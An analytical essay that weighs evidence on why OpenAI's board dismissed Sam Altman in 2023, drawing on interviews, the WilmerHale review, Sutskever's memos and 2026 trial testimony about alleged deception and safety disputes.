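The general outline proved more accurate. The New Yorker reported that some directors, after talking to one another, felt Altman had falsely told them that other directors supported Toner's removal. A person familiar with Altman's view said that he admitted having been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. If the directors were right, Shear's postscript was accurate, since they had dismissed Altman for deceiving them. But the deception concerned an attempt to remove one of the directors most worried about AI, and they could easily have seen that attempt as a threat to safety.

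### Shear's later interview

One LessWrong commenter gave a blunt version of the safety explanation, writing that, as far as the public knew, the affair began when Altman tried to "purge the board of serious AI safety advocates" and ended when he succeeded.

Another reader disagreed with nearly all of this. The reader thought it was unclear who had won, because Altman had lost his board seat and faced an investigation, and some of the new directors were said to take AI risk seriously. The reader also pointed out that Altman had spent months warning governments about AI, and argued that someone could be very worried about AI and still want to move fast if they thought the race could not be stopped and that OpenAI would run it more carefully than its rivals. The reader guessed that the employees had not seen a fight over safety, because such a fight would have split the company.

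The reader quoted an interview in support. In it, Shear had divided opinion on AI into four factions, by whether people wanted to slow down or speed up and whether they expected moderate or world-shattering effects. The interviewer asked whether Altman and the board had simply belonged to different factions. Shear answered that they did not differ significantly in how soon they expected advanced AI or how dangerous they thought it was, and that in his opinion the dispute "had nothing to do with that". He said he could not see into anyone's head, but had seen no evidence that such a difference was the cause.

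The interview is probably Shreeda Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, whose title fits the subject. It dates from between 22 November and the end of December 2023, since Shear had already left OpenAI and the reader who quoted it referred to Altman's 2023 meetings with governments as "earlier this year".

Shear's answer seriously weakens the argument from "specific". He introduced it by saying "I said this publicly on Twitter", so he believed he was repeating his postscript. But this time he left out the qualifier and denied that beliefs about danger had anything to do with the removal. If he had written "specific" because the broader denial was false, he had no need to volunteer that denial a few weeks later. He also knew more by then. On 20 November he had spoken to the directors for a few hours at most, but by the time of the interview he had spent two days negotiating for them.

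His answer does not refute the claim about a purge, however, because Toner and McCauley lost their seats, whatever the reason for Altman's dismissal. Shear was also talking about what the two sides believed. People who agree on how dangerous AI is and how soon it will arrive can still disagree about how fast one company should move or whether its chief executive should choose the people who oversee him.

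## What the investigation, the former directors and sworn testimony showed, December 2023 to 2026

### Toner's first account

Helen Toner told the Wall Street Journal on 7 December 2023 that the board had dismissed Altman because of a lack of trust, not AI safety. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* that she declined to discuss particular incidents. After stepping down, Toner had written on X that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

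Unlike Shear, Toner had voted on the removal, so she knew her own reasons firsthand. Her denial is also broader than his, because it covers a general worry about pace as well as any particular dispute. But she had a reason to play down safety. Khosla had publicly blamed the affair on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", and Toner, who had ties to that movement, still worked on AI policy. Although she wrote "we", she could be certain only of her own reasons.

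The interview also gave some background to the remark, quoted in the staff letter, that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Toner said a company lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic and argued that even OpenAI's destruction might fit the mission. If this was the exchange behind the quoted remark, her argument was about a nonprofit director's duties and to whom they are owed, and had little to do with how dangerous she thought the company's models were.

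The dispute over Toner's paper shows how the two explanations can overlap. It began with her criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, but some directors complained that Altman had deceived them in order to remove her, though he denied trying to manipulate them. A rough test for such complaints is whether the directors would still have objected if Altman had told them the truth. If so, the dispute was about how much risk to take; if not, it was about honesty, even when the subject was safety. In Toner's case, the directors might still have resisted her removal, but they would have had no deception to complain about.

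### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed a special committee to look into the dismissal, and on 8 December 2023 the committee retained the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, OpenAI executives and the prior board's advisers. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, with a summary that the committee released. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

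- A breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The board's public statement that day "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons.
- Concerns about "product safety or security" did not lead to the decision, and neither did worries about the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
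- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding on motive supports Shear and goes further than he did, since it lacks the qualifier "specific" and also covers the pace of development, which Lightcap's memo had not mentioned. It leaves one gap, because "product safety" usually means the safety of things a company sells. A director could have no complaint about ChatGPT and still fear what Altman would do with AGI.

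The other findings are easy to overread. By endorsing the board's statement, WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had acted because they thought Altman was not candid, but not that they were right about him. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether WilmerHale found that Altman had lied, because a board can decide to keep a chief executive it has caught in a lie. Some readers took the phrase to mean that WilmerHale had found no lies, assuming that lying to a board would require dismissal. Fortune (2024) pointed out at the time that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust or how it had led to a dismissal.

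On the committee's recommendation, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. Bret Taylor, now its chair, said the conclusion about Altman and Brockman was unanimous. The board still included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline, new governance guidelines and new board committees. None of these measures dealt with testing models or slowing their release.

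### The missing report

Shear had promised a full written report. The public got only the committee's summary, and in April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no fuller report existed. In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said they had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. OpenAI's announcement fits his account, since it describes WilmerHale briefing the committee "several times" and doesn't mention a written report.

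Altman told the reporters he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Farrow thought the statement was untrue but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. Some board members told The New Yorker that doubts about the review could require another investigation.

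People also disagree about how much WilmerHale examined. Mowshowitz, summarising the article, called the inquiry "mostly fake" and wrote that WilmerHale kept to narrow questions of possible criminality and looked for a way to acquit Altman. A forum comment from March 2024, *An OA update*, had already relayed a claim that the investigators were looking only at the dismissal and were not offering witnesses confidentiality. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale evaluated the management and governance problems people had raised with the prior board, and others it found itself.

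A narrow inquiry would weaken WilmerHale's conclusions about Altman more than its conclusions about the directors. Investigators cannot judge years of alleged deception without examining those years, but they can learn a good deal about why four people voted as they did by interviewing them and reading their messages. But the summary came from a committee of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI had good reason to want the public to hear that safety was not involved. The best support for that finding is that Toner, who had no wish to help Altman, had said much the same three months earlier.

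### Toner and McCauley in 2024

In May 2024, Toner gave details on the podcast The TED AI Show that complicated Shear's account. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, making it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. She also said the board had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

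Taylor and Larry Summers, by then both directors, answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. They pointed out that it was built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it does not address Toner's complaint that nobody had told the board.

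Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT launched, later gave sworn testimony that matched what Toner had said two years before. She recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among top executives*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. Zilis was hardly neutral, since she works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI when she testified.

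Toner and McCauley also wrote an article for The Economist that month. According to The Decoder, they accused Altman of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", and argued in effect that someone of his character should not lead a company with so much potential influence. Taylor and Summers rejected this too. They cited the WilmerHale review, regretted that Toner kept returning to questions the review had examined, and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They could speak only about their own dealings with him, and they became directors after the events in dispute.

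The two explanations, dishonesty and a disagreement over safety, overlap most in Toner's claim that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She was accusing him of misdescribing the checks OpenAI had, not of wanting fewer checks than she did. But alleged dishonesty about safety was more serious for a board with OpenAI's mission, which may help explain why the directors thought it justified dismissal.

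### Sutskever's memos

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified about a memo he had written for the independent directors. In the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. The New Yorker later described about 70 pages of Slack messages Sutskever had assembled to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company. He sent the material in disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

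He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That further weakens gwern's theory about the Slack conversation.

Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's memos and the notes Dario Amodei kept while at OpenAI. They found a long series of alleged deceptions, each of which might have seemed minor on its own, but no single damning incident. Altman had allegedly offered two people the same job, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and "dissemble[d] about safety requirements". Only the last of these concerns safety, and it too is an allegation of deception.

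Sutskever connected this behaviour to AGI, concluding that it "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz also quoted him as saying that he did not think Altman was the person who should have his finger on the button. Sutskever seems to have reasoned that AGI would be dangerous, that whoever controlled it had to be trustworthy, and that Altman was not. A person can believe all of this without disagreeing with Altman about how dangerous AI is or how quickly to build it. This reasoning is close to the reason that best fits a strict reading of Shear's postscript, including the word "specific".

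In November 2025, Mowshowitz concluded from Sutskever's evidence that the board had dismissed Altman primarily over lying and bad management. Two years earlier, he had described a fight for control of OpenAI in which the directors wanted a more cautious company than Altman did. The two views are compatible, since lying to directors was one of the ways Altman was allegedly fighting for control, but the later view put less emphasis on AI risk.

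According to people on a call soon after the dismissal, the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told The New Yorker that he did not recall the exchange. If the people on the call remembered it correctly, the directors raised honesty with him in private as well as in public, which would make it less likely that their public explanation, that he was "not consistently candid", was a cover for something else.

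### The release in India and the promised computing power

The New Yorker article also gives the clearest example of the directors learning of a safety failure from someone other than Altman. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode "was kind of completely ignored".

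TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which describes the model as GPT-4, counts the release among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman. If so, safety played a fairly direct part in the dismissal, since the directors cared that Microsoft had skipped a safety check. But the charge against Altman was that he kept quiet about it. If he had reported it at the meeting, the directors would still have had a problem with Microsoft, and possibly with how OpenAI enforced its rules, but much less of one with him.

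The treatment of the Superalignment team looks more like a real dispute over how many resources to give safety. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent, and one researcher said that most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Some researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, would not have been satisfied even if OpenAI had honestly announced a figure of 2 per cent.

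This is the best candidate for a safety disagreement between Altman and a director who voted against him, but it is less clear that it had much to do with the vote. The other three directors may not have known about the shortfall in November 2023. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. Yet Murati had supplied much of the evidence about Altman's management. She and Sutskever apparently agreed that Altman could not be relied on but disagreed about what OpenAI owed its safety researchers, which would have made it easier for them to unite over his honesty than over safety.

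### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again. Anything that made Altman look dishonest helped his case, so his lawyers' questions brought out more about lying than about AI risk, but the witnesses answered under oath.

The court played Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati also said that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and pitted executives against one another. She was concerned that he would say "one thing to one person and completely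 the opposite to another person". Reuters reported that she accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government applied that phrase to Musk, which fits the rest of her answers less well.

The story about the safety board could fairly have made a director who heard it worry about Altman's attitude to risk. If Murati had believed him, a model could have been released without a review meant to catch dangers, and an executive who invents a legal exemption presumably wants to release something sooner. But in Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Murati describes her criticism as "completely management related". In 2023 she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him because she feared that the company would fall apart. She had also wanted him to stay as chief executive, which is hard to reconcile with thinking him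 a danger to the world.

McCauley's recorded testimony followed on 7 May. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported that she had voted to remove Altman over concerns that a pattern of lies and deception had fostered a toxic culture. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior", and Sutskever confirmed his memo, according to Fortune (2026). Three of the four directors who signed the dismissal had now given Altman's conduct as their reason under oath. They had not discovered that conduct independently, since Toner and McCauley had worked together on their public account and Sutskever had supplied the others with much of their evidence. Their testimony is still independent enough about motive, because each witness was describing his or her own vote.

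Altman defended his honesty on the stand. He had been more reflective with The New Yorker, where he attributed the complaints to a wish to please people and avoid conflict. He said this had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career, but that he had at least partly moved past it. According to Farrow, some of Altman's critics thought that a man they could not believe must not control a technology that might kill everyone, while others thought he would be a bad manager at any company. One unnamed board member told the magazine that the problem was "more about a practical inability to govern the company".

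The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jurors did not have to decide why the board had dismissed Altman.
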